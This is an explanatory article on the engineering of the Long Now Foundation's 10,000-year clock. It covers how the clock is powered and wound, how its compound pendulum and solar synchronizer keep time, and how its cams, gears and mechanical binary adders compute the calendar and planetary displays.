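The thermal winder usually supplies more energy than the pendulum needs, especially when days are sunny and nights are cold, and the surplus slowly raises the weight. At 250 joules a day, the full lift would take about 11 years. If nobody visits for long enough, the weight can reach the top, and the bells will ring on their own. Hillis says the clock then burns off the extra energy "just for the fun of it", but the ringing also uses energy that the weight can no longer store.

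The clock can keep time without visitors as long as its thermal winder works, but its dials never move without a visitor. Hackaday doubts that this is truly a 10,000-year clock because it draws part of its energy from visitors, which is a fair criticism of the dials.

### Why the dials wait for a visitor

Moving the dials and calendar takes much more energy than keeping the pendulum swinging, so the thermal winder never drives them. They keep showing the time of the last visit until somebody turns the hand wheel.

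The visitor has to move the dials forward through all the time since the last visit. Hillis and colleagues estimate that this can take from a few minutes to many hours, depending on how long it has been. Alexander Rose told NOVA Next that after 100 years "you would wind it for quite a while".

The display keeps the date of the last visit until someone winds it, and saving energy is only part of the reason. Tweney reports that the designers also wanted to encourage visitors to take part, and Hillis wants each person to see when somebody was last there. Visitors can make a rubbing of the display with their own date on it. The old date also helps a repairer by showing how long the clock has gone without visitors. One weakness is that a visitor who tires and stops winding halfway will leave the display on a date when nobody came. This is most likely after a long gap, when the record matters most.

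### How much energy the weight holds

A raised weight stores energy equal to its mass (m) times gravitational acceleration (g) times the height it can fall (h). The calculation here is an estimate and does not come from the builders. It assumes that the weight can travel 75 feet (22.9 meters), the planned length of the rack. Kelly's remark that visitors may have to climb up to 75 feet to reach the weight, depending on when someone last wound the clock, suggests the same distance.

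E = m × g × h = 4,536 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 22.9 m ≈ 1 million joules

One million joules (1 MJ) is about the food energy in a chocolate bar. A person can push a capstan at a steady power of about 75 watts, so two or three people would need one to two hours to lift the weight all the way, ignoring friction.

Spread over 500 years, the same energy provides an average of about 65 microwatts (millionths of a watt). The weight would sink 4.6 centimeters a year, and each ten-second cycle of the pendulum would get at most 0.65 thousandths of a joule. In practice it would get less, because gear friction uses some energy and the mechanism also has to move other parts at every five-minute tick.

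A typical grandfather clock has a 12-pound weight that falls about five feet in eight days, supplying about 115 microwatts. To run for 500 years on its weight alone, the Texas clock, with its 300-pound pendulum, would have to use little more than half that power. This may be possible because a heavy, slow pendulum can lose very little energy in each swing, but the margin is small. Over a single century, the Texas clock's weight could supply about 320 microwatts, nearly three times what the grandfather clock uses.

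### How long the clock can run alone

Published figures for the clock's endurance range from a few decades to ten thousand years, mostly because they are based on different assumptions. The last column shows the average power available if the weight were the only energy source, taking "a few decades" as 30 years.

| Claim | Source | What it assumes | Power from the weight alone |
|---|---|---|---|
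| A few decades | Hillis, 2024 | Something interferes with the daily temperature change | 1,070 microwatts |
| Over a century | Tweney, 2011 | The weight starts fully wound, and there is no solar power | 320 microwatts |
| 500 years | Long Now Foundation, current page | Nobody visits, but heated air keeps winding the clock | 65 microwatts |
| Up to 10,000 years | Hillis and colleagues, 2011 | Nobody visits, but days stay warmer than nights | 3 microwatts |

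The two shorter figures describe the reserve. Hillis is thinking of an asteroid impact or a volcanic eruption that disrupts the daily temperature change. A century is the best case, because a weight that starts halfway up runs the clock for only half as long. Hillis's "few decades" may allow for this, or the finished machine may have more friction than the designers expected in 2011.

The 10,000-year figure makes sense only if the thermal winder keeps lifting the weight. On the reserve alone, the clock would have to run on three microwatts, less than a thirtieth of what a grandfather clock uses, even though it is a much larger machine. Hillis and colleagues say that the system relies on daily temperature changes, and Kelly writes that the clock should run for 10,000 years with no visits at all.

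The 500-year figure is the hardest to explain. The foundation says the heated air provides enough force to keep the pendulum going for that long "without human intervention". But if the air is still winding the clock, a lack of energy would not stop it after 500 years. An older caption for the same device, in Kelly's essay, makes the same claim without a time limit. The foundation may have added 500 years as a cautious guess at how long the winder will work without cleaning or repair. The figure could also be an estimate of the reserve that was put in the wrong sentence, but it would then be several times longer than the other two estimates.

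To last ten thousand years, the thermal winder must go through 3.65 million cycles of day and night. A test at one cycle a second could cover that many in six weeks, but it would show little about leaks and corrosion. The parts near the surface also don't have the steady temperature of the shaft. If the winder failed, the clock would run on its reserve, and people would need to climb up and wind it at least once every century or so.

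## Keeping correct time with a pendulum and the Sun

An error of one second a day adds up to six weeks over ten thousand years. Hillis needed a time source that would stay accurate for that long without interruption, but he couldn't find one.

### Why one time source wasn't enough

All 22 candidates on Hillis's list had a serious fault. Mechanisms inside the clock, such as a pendulum, a spring or flowing water, run in any weather but drift. The Sun and stars stay in step with the Earth's rotation, but clouds hide them. Atomic and quartz oscillators keep excellent time, but Hillis rejected them as too high-tech to maintain. He also rejected human ritual, which presumably meant people counting the days, because it involved "too much dependence on humans". At the time he was happy to depend on people to wind the clock, perhaps because a stopped clock is easier to notice than a miscounted day.

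Hillis's solution, according to the Long Now Foundation's early web page, was to "use an unreliable timer to adjust an inaccurate timer". He called the combination a phase-locked loop, a term from radio engineering. In a radio, such a circuit compares its own oscillator with an incoming signal and adjusts the oscillator whenever the two get out of step. If the signal fades, the oscillator keeps running without it. In the clock, the pendulum is the oscillator and the noon Sun is the signal.

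The pendulum and the Sun work well together because they fail in different ways. A pendulum's error is tiny over a day but adds up to a large one over a century. Clouds can hide the Sun on a given day, but a sunny noon will be as good a time signal in a hundred years as it is this week.

Unlike most radio circuits, which change the oscillator's speed, the clock leaves the pendulum alone and changes the count of its swings. A pendulum that runs slightly fast will therefore stay fast, and the clock will have to keep making the same correction.

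### How a six-foot pendulum can swing so slowly

The time a simple pendulum takes to swing out and back (T) depends on its length (L) and on gravitational acceleration (g):

T = 2π × √(L / g)

For a ten-second cycle, L has to be about 25 meters, or 82 feet. The clock's pendulum is only about six feet long, although Physics Today gives three meters. It can be this short because it has weight above its pivot as well as below. When it tilts, gravity pulls the lower weight back toward the middle and the upper weight further away from it. The two pulls nearly cancel, so the pendulum returns slowly. For a pendulum of this kind the formula becomes:

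T = 2π × √(I / (M × g × d))

I is the pendulum's moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to set the pendulum turning; M is its mass; and d is the distance from the pivot down to the center of gravity. For two equal weights six feet apart, d would have to be about 3.4 centimeters to give a ten-second cycle. The real pendulum has a more complicated shape, but its center of gravity must also be close to the pivot.

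However, this design makes the clock's rate very sensitive to small changes in balance. In the simplified pendulum above, with the 110-kilogram mass that Physics Today reports, about 70 milligrams of dust on the lower weight alone, roughly the weight of three grains of rice, would change the rate by 0.8 seconds a day. Dust that settled evenly on both weights would do less harm, but the quartz case around the pendulum is still important for accuracy as well as wear.

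Temperature also changes the pendulum's rate. Titanium expands as it warms, and the larger pendulum swings more slowly, losing about 0.37 seconds a day for each degree Celsius of warming. The shaft stays at the same temperature all year, but deep rock slowly follows the long-term average surface temperature. If the local climate warmed by 3°C, an uncompensated titanium pendulum would eventually lose another 1.1 seconds a day.

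*Enhanced compound pendulums and systems* (Hillis, 2013, US patent 8,475,034) describes a solution that uses the material above the pivot. The pendulum is made of materials that expand by different amounts, so warming shifts its balance slightly as it grows. Gravity then pulls it back a little harder, which offsets the slowing caused by expansion. In the simplified pendulum, the lower arm would have to expand about 8% more than the upper one. According to the patent abstract, the design compensates "to the first order", meaning that it cancels all but a small part of the effect.

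The patent also describes a way to compensate for changes in air pressure. Air buoys up a pendulum very slightly, and the effect changes with the weather. If the pendulum has the same shape above and below the pivot but its upper half is less dense, the buoyancy on the two halves cancels out while gravity still pulls the heavier lower half down.

Hillis and colleagues aimed to keep this pendulum's error below 800 milliseconds a day, or about nine parts per million, which is a modest target for a precision clock. The best pendulum clocks of the 1920s kept time to about a second a year, but they ran in sealed tanks at low pressure and needed expert care. Corrections from the Sun let Hillis accept a less accurate pendulum that could run in ordinary air.

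Hillis and colleagues specify a gravity pendulum for the Texas clock. Europa Star calls it a torsion pendulum, which twists instead of swinging, but this fits the 1999 prototype. By 2017 the design's cycle had changed from ten seconds to 7.5, and the seven-second cycle in Europa Star and NOVA Next is probably the later figure, rounded. Forty 7.5-second cycles make the same five-minute tick as 30 ten-second cycles, so the change would not affect the rest of the mechanism.

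### Five kinds of time

Hillis and colleagues describe five kinds of time in the clock, all of which advance in five-minute steps. The clock doesn't convert pendulum swings directly into the time on its dial.

| Kind of time | How the clock produces it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum Time | Counts the pendulum's cycles and advances after every 30 | Starting point for the other four |
| Uncorrected Solar Time | Adds the equation of time to Pendulum Time | Comparison with the noon Sun |
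| Corrected Solar Time | Adds or subtracts ticks when sunlight shows an error | The clock's lasting record of solar time |
| Displayed Solar Time | Catches up with Corrected Solar Time when a visitor winds the dials | Sun dial and calendar |
| Orrery Time | Removes the expected slowing of the Earth's rotation from Displayed Solar Time | Moon, planets and stars |

Corrected Solar Time is the most important of these for keeping the clock accurate. It is a simple sum:

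Corrected Solar Time = starting time + pendulum ticks + equation of time + all correction ticks so far

It matches a good sundial at the site, not a visitor's watch. In summer, solar noon there comes at about 2 p.m. Central time.

The number of kinds later grew to nine, still with a precision of five minutes (Hillis, 2017, *Long-Term Timekeeping in the Clock of the Long Now*). Most of the additions divide the original kinds more finely, with separate versions for the displays of the Sun, Moon and planets.

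### The correction rule

In the 2011 design, the clock's ticks fall on either side of noon, at 2.5 minutes before and 2.5 minutes after. When sunlight reaches the synchronizer, one of three things happens:

- If the tick before noon hasn't happened yet, the clock is slow, and the mechanism adds one tick.
- If the tick after noon has already happened, the clock is fast, and the mechanism subtracts one tick.
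- If the sunlight arrives between the two ticks, the mechanism makes no change.

The clock can add or subtract at most one tick on any day. For example, if noon sunlight arrives when the clock's internal time is 11:50, an extra tick moves it to 11:55. Another tick at the next sunny noon brings it to 12:00, and the corrections stop.

Subtracting a tick would make the clock repeat five minutes, and turning the shaft backward could strain the machinery or ring the bells twice. The designers therefore added a mechanism that stores "borrowed time". It holds the shaft still for five minutes while the count catches up, so the shaft never turns backward. The correction is limited to one tick a day, so no pause lasts longer than five minutes.

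This coarse five-minute tick has two advantages. It speeds up recovery, since one-minute ticks would need five times as many sunny days to remove the same error. It also makes noon easier to detect. The Sun moves more than twice its width across the sky in five minutes, so the optics don't have to pick out its direction very precisely.

### A century without the Sun

An error of 800 milliseconds a day comes to 292 seconds a year, just under one tick. If the pendulum always errs in the same direction, which is the worst case, the error grows like this:

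| Time without sunlight | Error | Sunny days needed to recover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 minutes | 1 |
| 10 years | 49 minutes | 10 |
| 100 years | 8.1 hours | 97 |
| 148 years | 12 hours | 144 |

The synchronizer can correct an error of up to twelve hours because it doesn't distinguish one noon from another. Suppose the clock is 13 hours slow. When the Sun reaches its highest point on Tuesday, the clock's internal time is 11 p.m. on Monday. Because that is 11 hours after a noon, the correction rule treats the clock as fast, and the mechanism subtracts ticks until the clock has the right time of day on the wrong date.

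Hillis and colleagues accept that several centuries of overcast skies could make the calendar gain or lose days, but they say the correct solar time would return with the Sun. A wrong date is a failure of the longevity principle, since the clock displays a calendar. But someone who knew the true date, or could work it out from the sky, could detect the error.

Tree rings give some idea of how long the Sun might be hidden. The Long Now Foundation's *How many cloudy years per millennia?* describes work by Matthew Salzer of the University of Arizona, who took cores from bristlecone pines, including some on the foundation's land in Nevada. These trees add almost no wood in a very cold or dark year. The cores show more than 20 separate years like this over 5,000 years, some of which match known volcanic eruptions.

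That would mean about 40 bad years in the clock's lifetime. Even if the Sun didn't shine at all in those years, the clock would lose only one tick for each isolated year. The danger is probably smaller than the tree rings suggest, because a summer can be too cold for a pine to grow and still have plenty of clear noons. A run of more than a century of sunless years could make the clock fail, but 5,000 years of tree rings contain nothing close to that.

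### The equation-of-time cam

The equation of time reaches its extremes in mid-February, when a sundial is about 14 minutes slow, and in early November, when it is about a quarter of an hour fast.

The difference has two causes. The Earth moves faster along its orbit when it is nearer the Sun, which now happens in January, and this effect repeats once a year. The tilt of the Earth's axis also changes how quickly the Sun appears to move eastward, and that effect repeats twice a year. The equation of time is the sum of these two effects.

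Early eighteenth-century clockmakers built this correction into some of their clocks with a flat, kidney-shaped cam that turned once a year while a follower rested on its edge. A flat cam repeats the same correction every year, which is good enough for an ordinary clock's lifetime. But the date when the Earth is closest to the Sun moves through the whole calendar in about 21,000 years. In ten thousand years it will fall near the middle of the year, and the two effects will add up very differently.

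Hillis solved this by making the cam three-dimensional. Each horizontal slice is a flat cam for one period, and the slices merge into a smooth, twisted shape that resembles a human torso. The cam turns about once a year while the follower slowly climbs it. According to the Long Now Foundation's *The Equation of Time Cam*, the builders made the full-size version from stainless steel in 2018. It is 10.2 inches tall, with one inch for each thousand years and a little extra at both ends. The follower therefore rises a thousandth of an inch a year. The extra height at the top gives future engineers about a century to make a new cam before the follower reaches the end.

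The cam doesn't turn exactly once per year. Hillis and colleagues chose a "cam year" of 365.2222 days, which is about 28 minutes shorter than the year of the seasons. Over ten thousand years the difference adds up to a little more than half a turn. This does no harm, because the designers could shift each slice of the cam to match, and it contributes to the twist. They chose the figure because gears can produce it easily and because it "makes a beautifully shaped cam". (The paper prints the gear ratio as 2958/81, which comes to only 36.5. A missing digit explains this, since 29583/81 gives the right answer.)

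Corrected Solar Time turns the cam and also depends on the cam's output. This loop works because the equation of time changes by at most about 30 seconds a day. If the clock were eight hours wrong, the cam would be a third of a day out of position, and its correction would be wrong by at most about ten seconds.

The cam is one of the clock's less transparent parts. A stranger could watch it turn and the follower move, but would need to know some astronomy to understand why it has that shape. Making a replacement would be harder still, because the original required JPL, the NASA laboratory that calculates planetary positions, to extend its model of the solar system ten thousand years ahead.

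### The slowing Earth

The cam also has to allow for changes in the length of the day. Tides raised by the Moon drag on the Earth, and the day is getting longer by about 1.8 milliseconds per century. The change is tiny, but a clock that counts days of fixed length adds up the extra time from every one of them. After c centuries, the total is:

½ × 0.0018 seconds × 36,525 days × c² ≈ 33 × c² seconds

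That is 33 seconds after one century and about 329,000 seconds, or 3.8 days, after a hundred centuries, which matches the figure Hillis and colleagues give.

Near the start of the paper, however, they put the difference at 2 × 10⁵ seconds, or 2.3 days. The two figures can't both result from a slowing of 1.8 milliseconds per day per century. They probably used the larger one, because their table of gear ratios is based on an average solar day of 86,400.09 seconds, and an extra 0.09 seconds a day for ten thousand years comes to 3.8 days. The smaller figure may come from an earlier estimate with a slower change.

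The prediction is also much less certain than 3.8 days suggests. Hillis and colleagues put the uncertainty in the average length of the day at about ten parts per million, which comes to 37 days either way over the clock's lifetime. The main reason is ice. If the ice sheets near the poles melt, their water spreads through the oceans and moves farther from the Earth's axis. The Earth then turns more slowly, like a skater who stretches out her arms. An ice age would have the opposite effect. (Physics Today's 2012 article has this backward, since it quotes Hillis as saying that melting ice caps would make the Earth spin faster.)

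In 2010 Hillis asked the astrophysicist Michael Busch to work out how large the effect of melting could be. Busch also arrived at 37 days, for the complete melting of the Antarctic or Greenland ice sheets. Most of the ice is in Antarctica, so losing Greenland's alone would presumably have a much smaller effect.

The uncertainty of 37 days is spread over ten thousand years, so it amounts to at most 0.86 seconds a day, about the same as the pendulum's own error. The synchronizer removes both errors in the same way, so the clock's noon won't end up 37 days wrong. If the two errors added together, the clock would drift by nearly two ticks a year instead of one, and it could go about 71 years without sunlight, instead of 148, before the date was at risk.

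The larger problem is that the clock could lose track of the season. It counts solar days, and ten thousand years may contain more or fewer of them than Hillis expected. The cams could then be set for late April when it is really mid-March. The Moon display would also be wrong, but visitors can adjust that by observation.

### Steering a beam of light down the shaft

In the 2011 design, an error in tracking the season could have stopped the clock from correcting itself by the Sun. The noon Sun is about 47 degrees higher in June than in December, and its light had to travel down a 500-foot shaft to the sensor. A second cam turned a prism at the top of the shaft to follow the Sun's height through the year. Around the equinoxes, the noon Sun rises or sinks by about 0.4 degrees a day, so a cam that was 37 days off would point the prism about 14 degrees away from the Sun. The light would miss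 the sensor, and without a correction the clock's error would grow.

The designers therefore had the cam sweep the prism back and forth across all the angles that were still plausible 12 times a year, rather than hold it at the most likely one. The range would be narrow in the early centuries, so the prism would hardly move, and would widen as the uncertainty grew. The equation-of-time cam followed the same pattern, so that whenever the prism lined up with the Sun, the time correction would match the date on which the prism had been aimed.

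This was clever, but it had two drawbacks. After several thousand years, the light might have only about 12 chances a year to reach the sensor, and clouds would block some of them. The clock's accuracy would also depend on a moving prism at the most exposed point of the site.

### From a metal strip to a quartz lens

The sensor at the other end of the beam has also changed several times. In the 2002 version that Gibbs described, noon sunlight came through a slit in the cavern ceiling and fell on a bimetallic strip, two bonded metals that expand by different amounts. As the strip warmed, it bent and released a weight that reset the clock.

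A prototype that the Long Now Foundation displayed in San Francisco instead used a wire of nickel-titanium, a shape-memory alloy. After being stretched cold, the wire returns to its earlier length once it warms past a certain temperature. A bimetallic strip bends gradually, so a warm afternoon might bend it partway, while the wire acts more like a switch. But the wire fits the maintainability principle poorly, because getting the right switching temperature requires very exact proportions of the two metals.

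By 2011 the designers had replaced the wire with the sealed air chamber that the Long Now Foundation still describes. Heated air in the chamber pushes a piston. Like the thermal winder, the chamber would fail if it leaked, but a repairer could understand it and might be able to make a rough substitute.

The next and biggest change appears in Hillis's 2016 recording for Web of Stories, where he no longer describes daily corrections. Instead, the large quartz lens catches the Sun when it shines down the shaft at the summer solstice, and focuses it on a box that warms up. In a 2019 interview, Axel and Hillis also discuss a clock that adjusts itself on the summer solstice, and in 2024 Hillis wrote that the light reaches the chamber "around the summer solstice". Europa Star still described daily corrections with a prism and wire in 2024, but that seems to be the older design.

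The solstice is a good choice because the Sun's noon height hardly changes then. For about nine days on either side, the noon Sun stays within half its width of its highest point, so a fixed lens can catch it. The clock also no longer needs to predict the season to find the Sun, since light reaches the lens only when the season is right. The prediction still slightly affects the equation of time. With today's values, a cam that was 37 days off at the June solstice would cause an error of about five minutes, or one tick.

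The Sun is never directly overhead in West Texas, which is north of the tropics, though Hillis speaks of it as if it were. Even on the June solstice, the noon Sun at the site is about eight degrees from overhead. Something has to turn the beam to send it straight down the shaft, and Hillis mentions that the team made giant quartz prisms as well as lenses. The *Equation of Time Cam* page describes the Sun reaching the clock around both solstices, but the December Sun is far too low for a fixed system aimed at the June Sun.

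The noon Sun at the June solstice will also get lower, because the tilt of the Earth's axis is slowly decreasing. In ten thousand years the Sun will be about 0.8 degrees lower than it is now, which is more than its own width. Either the optics must accept light from a range of heights, or somebody will have to adjust them. If they accept the whole range from the start, they should admit the noon Sun's light at first for about two weeks on each side of the solstice, and for fewer days as the centuries pass.

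The system first worked at solar noon on the June solstice in 2025. Hillis watched from the clock chamber as the beam came down and lit up the lens, and the clock synchronized itself to the Sun. The test was important because the optics, the heated chamber and the mechanism all had to work together inside the mountain. One success can't show how the clock would recover from a large error, or whether the lens will still catch enough light after gathering centuries of dust.

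### Can one tick a day still be enough?

The one-tick rule made sense when the clock was expected to receive hundreds of corrections a year. If sunlight reaches the sensor only around the solstice, recovery takes much longer. The table shows the 2011 rule applied to a clock that is 97 ticks wrong after a century without the Sun, and it includes the pendulum's continuing drift of almost one tick a year.

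| Sunny noons that reach the sensor each year | Time to recover from a sunless century |
|---|---|
| 250 | 5 months |
| 12 | 9 years |
| 5 | 24 years |
| 2 | 95 years |
| 1 | 3,700 years |

With 12 usable noons a year, the old rule still works, but slowly, leaving the clock wrong for nine years. With only one usable noon a year, the rule barely corrects the pendulum's drift as fast as it accumulates, and after a few cloudy solstices it would never catch up.

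Hillis told Web of Stories that the clock would stay adjusted if it got one sunny solstice day every 20 or 30 years, which seems to rule out a correction limit of one tick. At 800 milliseconds a day, the clock would drift by 20 to 30 ticks in that time, and a correction under that limit would recover only one.

Hillis's figure could work in two ways. The pendulum could be far more accurate than the 2011 target. To drift by only one tick in 22 years, it would need an error of about 37 milliseconds a day, which the best pendulum clocks have beaten, but only under protected conditions. Or the synchronizer could correct the whole error at once. Hillis's wording points to the second, since he says the sunlight lets the clock adjust itself "so that it's perfectly on time". The later design also fits this explanation, because it uses the full difference between the observed noon and the clock's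 own noon, so its corrected time can jump by more than one tick.

Correcting the whole error at once suits a clock that rarely gets sunlight, but it lets a false signal cause a larger error. Under the old rule, a false signal could shift the clock by only five minutes, and the next sunny noon would correct it. With full correction, a visitor's lamp or a fire that heated the sensor at the wrong moment could shift the clock by hours, and the next chance to fix it might be a year away. A fast clock would also have to pause for longer. After 22 years of drift at the 2011 rate, the pause could last an hour and 47 minutes.

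The synchronizer may avoid the worst of this by responding only to signals fairly close to the expected noon. In describing the nickel-titanium prototype, the foundation mentions such a limit and says the clock must be accurate enough to stay within it during sunless years. A narrow range protects the clock from false signals but shortens the time it can go without the Sun.

The designers seem to have settled on 22 years as the longest safe gap. In a 2014 weather investigation that Hillis cites, Grossman, LaPorte and Walker tested whether clouds could block the solstice Sun for that long. Since the climate of West Texas may change, they used weather records from around the world. They found no place where today's weather would give more than a 1% chance of 22 blocked solstices in a row at any time in ten thousand years.

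That result is reassuring, but it depends on how one year's weather relates to the next year's. If the years are independent, the chance stays below 1% as long as clouds block fewer than about 55% of solstices. A long volcanic winter or a lasting change in climate could make cloudy solstices cluster, and today's records contain few examples of either. The lens also has to stay clean and correctly aimed, because dust blocks sunlight as clouds do but doesn't clear by itself.

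## Calculating the displays and bell sequences

The synchronizer keeps the clock's count of days correct. For visitors, the clock has to convert that count into a calendar date, the positions of the Moon and planets, and an order for ringing ten bells. Hillis has used both gear trains and a mechanical form of digital logic that stores numbers as the positions of pins.

### What gears can calculate

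A gear train multiplies a rate of turning by a fraction. If a 12-tooth gear drives a 60-tooth one, the larger gear turns once for every five turns of the smaller. Each added pair of gears multiplies the rate by another fraction, so the overall ratio is always one whole number divided by another. Astronomical periods are almost never simple fractions of a day, so a clockmaker has to find a fraction that is close enough and whose numerator and denominator have factors small enough to use as tooth counts.

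The astronomical clock in Strasbourg Cathedral, which started running in 1842, shows how closely gears can approximate an astronomical cycle. One of its displays follows the sidereal day, the time the Earth takes to turn once relative to the stars, which is about four minutes shorter than a solar day. The science writer Brian Hayes, in an essay with the same title as Levy's, *Clock of Ages*, calculates that an exact ratio would need gears with nearly 80 million teeth. The builder, Jean-Baptiste Schwilgué, instead used 1 + (450/611 × 1/269), which is off by less than a second per century.

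Hillis still wanted to avoid gears. In his patent for the serial bit adder (*Bit serial mechanical adder*, Google Patents), he objects that accurate ratios require a very large number of teeth. Schwilgué's clock suggests that this is manageable. The other objection was wear, which *Rethinking Machines* (Standage, 2001) gives as the reason Hillis ruled gears out. The Long Now Foundation argues that worn gears slip, so even the best clocks build up errors after a few hundred years.

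A worn gear tooth leaves some slack, so a pointer may sit slightly ahead of or behind its proper place. The slack doesn't add up from year to year, because the gears still advance tooth by tooth. The lasting error comes when a tooth wears so thin that it breaks or skips, which leaves the display permanently wrong by one tooth.

A pin in digital logic has only two positions, which stand for 0 and 1. If it loses a fifth of its thickness, it is still clearly in one position or the other, so the mechanism reads the same number. But if a pin wears enough to end up in the wrong position, the stored number changes, and nothing in the mechanism corrects it.

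### One turn of the serial bit adder

The adder adds the same fraction to a running total at every turn. When the total reaches one, the adder moves a display forward one step and keeps the remainder as the new total.

A simplified version of the adder might add 3/8 on each turn. Its total goes from 0 to 3/8, then 6/8, then 9/8, at which point the display moves one step and 1/8 stays in the adder. After eight turns, the display has moved exactly three steps and the total is back at zero. The steps are unevenly spaced, but their average rate is exact because the adder keeps every remainder.

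The real device has two rows of pins. The fixed pins hold the fraction to be added, in binary, and movable pins on small levers hold the running total. A slider passes over both rows, starting with the smallest binary digit. It can be in any of four positions, numbered 0 to 3, and its position counts the ones it has met. Four things happen at each digit:

1. The movable pin pushes the slider along one position if the pin stands for 1.
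2. The fixed pin does the same.
3. The slider steers the movable pin to its new value, which is 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even.
4. The fixed pin resets the slider to position 1 if there is a carry (a count of 2 or 3) and to position 0 if there isn't.

In the toy adder's third turn, the running total is 6/8 (110 in binary) and the fixed pins hold 3/8 (011).

| Digit | Carry in | Movable pin | Fixed pin | Count | New value | Carry out |
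|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eighths | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Quarters | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Halves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The last carry has no digit left to go to, so it becomes the signal that moves the display. The movable pins now read 001, or 1/8.

Between turns, a track holds every pin in place so that vibration can't flip it. At every turn, the track also pushes each movable pin to a neutral middle position before the slider sends it to its next value, so the pin moves even when its value stays the same. Hillis wanted this because idle parts can rust and bind. The drawback is that the pins slide more. At two turns a day, each movable pin makes this movement about 7.3 million times in ten thousand years.

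### Mercury in 27 bits

Hillis's orrery of 2005 has six of these adders stacked in its base, one for each planet from Mercury to Saturn. According to the Long Now Foundation, the adders are designed to calculate once at noon and once at midnight, and each has 27 fixed and 27 movable pins and an output that drives a six-sided Geneva wheel. In a Geneva mechanism, a pin on a turning driver enters one of the wheel's slots, pushes the wheel around by one position and leaves. A curved block on the driver then holds the wheel still until the pin comes around again.

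Suppose that each step of the Geneva wheel moves Mercury a sixth of the way around its orbit. Mercury takes 87.969 days to go around the Sun, which is 175.938 turns of the adder. The fixed pins therefore have to store this fraction:

6 / 175.938 ≈ 0.0341

With 27 pins, the adder can store any whole number of units of 1/134,217,728. The closest to Mercury's fraction is 4,577,208 units, so the pins would read 0000 1000 1011 1010 1111 0111 000. The rounding error is at most half a unit per turn, and over ten thousand years it adds up to no more than this:

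½ × (1 / 134,217,728) × 7.3 million turns × 60° ≈ 1.6°

For Mercury's actual fraction the error is smaller still, at about 0.7 degrees.

With steps of 60 degrees, though, Mercury would jump every 15 days and Saturn would stay still for nearly five years at a time. The foundation says that the prototype updates the planets' positions twice a day, so additional gears between the Geneva wheels and the planets probably make the steps smaller. They would reduce the rounding error in the same proportion.

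Boing Boing's *Unveiling of second Long Now clock in Bay Area* (2005) quotes project documents that describe an orrery with 28 bits, and Standage also counts 28 levers for each number in the 1999 clock. The extra bit may signal the overflow, since Hillis's patent uses the highest digit in the total for this.

An adder's accuracy depends on the number set into it. The patent gives the lunar month as 29.5303882 days, but the true average is about 29.5306, so the patent's fourth decimal digit is probably a mistake. An adder that used the patent's figure would make the Moon display wrong by about 25 days after ten thousand years.

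### The gear ratios in the 2011 paper

By 2011, when Hillis and colleagues described the Texas clock, its design included gear trains for the astronomical displays. Their paper lists the period each display needs, in average solar days over the next ten thousand years, and the period its gears produce. The last column of the table below is calculated from those two periods.

| Display | Period needed (days) | Period from gears (days) | Error after 10,000 years |
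|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 87.96916 | 87.96915 | 3° ahead |
| Venus | 224.70057 | 224.70380 | 84° behind |
| Earth | 365.25599 | 365.25641 | 4° behind |
| Mars | 686.97913 | 686.97854 | 2° ahead |
| Jupiter | 4,332.595 | 4,332.798 | 14° behind |
| Saturn | 10,759.070 | 10,755.497 | 41° ahead |
| Phase of the Moon | 29.5305702 | 29.5305709 | 1° behind |

The Moon's gears would be off by about two hours after ten thousand years. Over the same period, Venus would end up 53 days late and Saturn more than three years early. Hillis and colleagues write that all the displays should stay accurate to within a five-minute tick. Their own gear ratios make that impossible for the planets, so they presumably mean that the time driving the displays will be that accurate.

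The small errors hardly matter, because the orrery turns each planet at its average speed and doesn't model the planets' elliptical orbits. Mercury's speed varies so much that even a perfect gear train would show it up to 24 degrees from its true place. Venus has a nearly circular orbit, so almost all of its error would come from the gears. That drift is less than a degree per century, and visitors probably wouldn't notice it for several centuries.

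Gears could track Venus far more accurately. Three pairs with 163, 61 and 192 teeth on the driven wheels and 12, 12 and 59 on the drivers give a period of 224.700565 days, which would leave an error of less than a hundredth of a degree after ten thousand years. A 163-tooth wheel is awkward to cut because 163 is prime, but it is well within a clockmaker's ability. Hillis and colleagues may have preferred fewer gears or easier tooth counts. They made that choice for the equation-of-time cam, whose corrected ratio of 29583/81 reduces to 19 × 173 / 9.

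The gears for the year of the seasons are only about four hours out over ten thousand years, measured against the average year length that the paper gives elsewhere for that period. Measured against the target in the paper's table, the error would be about three days, because the target is 365.2418 days and the gears give 365.2415. That target is based on the present length of the year, which is slowly changing.

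The planets' periods are averages too. Jon Giorgini of JPL did the planetary calculations, according to Physics Today. He and his co-authors sampled each planet's computed position every 1 to 50 days from 2011 to 12011, fitted a single slowly turning ellipse to each set of positions, and took the period from that ellipse.

### Does the Texas clock use gears or adders?

Sources disagree on this. Europa Star wrote in 2024 that the Texas clock uses 32-bit binary logic "instead of standard reduction gears". MIT Alumni Association's *Alumnus Designs the Future of Time* also describes it as 32-bit, with a precision of one day in 20,000 years. That precision is plausible for an adder, because one that turned twice a day and counted years with 32 bits would be off by at most 0.6 days after 20,000 years.

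The designers' paper, which specifies gear trains, is better evidence than Europa Star's account. Europa Star's descriptions of the pendulum and the solar sensor fit earlier versions of the clock, so its description of the logic is probably out of date too. The Texas clock most likely has gears for its dials and orreries, digital logic for its bells, and no serial bit adders.

Hillis and colleagues don't explain why they went back to gears. Appearance may have been one reason, since Alexander Rose told Tweney that the clock has to impress people visually as much as it has to work. Gears are also easier for a stranger to understand, because anyone who can count teeth can work out a gear ratio, while the pins of an adder make sense only to someone who recognizes binary numbers.

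### Displays that add rotations

Some displays don't need a separate gear train, because the clock can add two rotations it already has. The stars go around the sky once more each year than the Sun does, so the clock gets the sidereal day by adding one turn a year to the Sun's motion. Schwilgué's ratio works the same way. The 1 is the solar day, and the small fraction after it comes to one turn in 365.242 days.

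The Moon display subtracts instead. Its dial has a disk that goes around with the Sun and carries pictures of 16 lunar phases, one of which shows through an opening. The opening normally moves with the disk, but about every 44 hours it steps back a sixteenth of a turn and uncovers the next phase. Sixteen steps make a full lunar month.

The clock will have two orreries. The Copernican one shows the planets going around the Sun, and the Ptolemaic one shows them as they appear from the Earth. The Ptolemaic orrery uses the same orbital periods, but its mechanism also has to allow for the Earth's movement, so its planets sometimes stop and go backward, as they seem to do in the night sky. The Long Now Foundation says the Texas orrery will be four times as large as the 2005 prototype, which is about eight feet tall.

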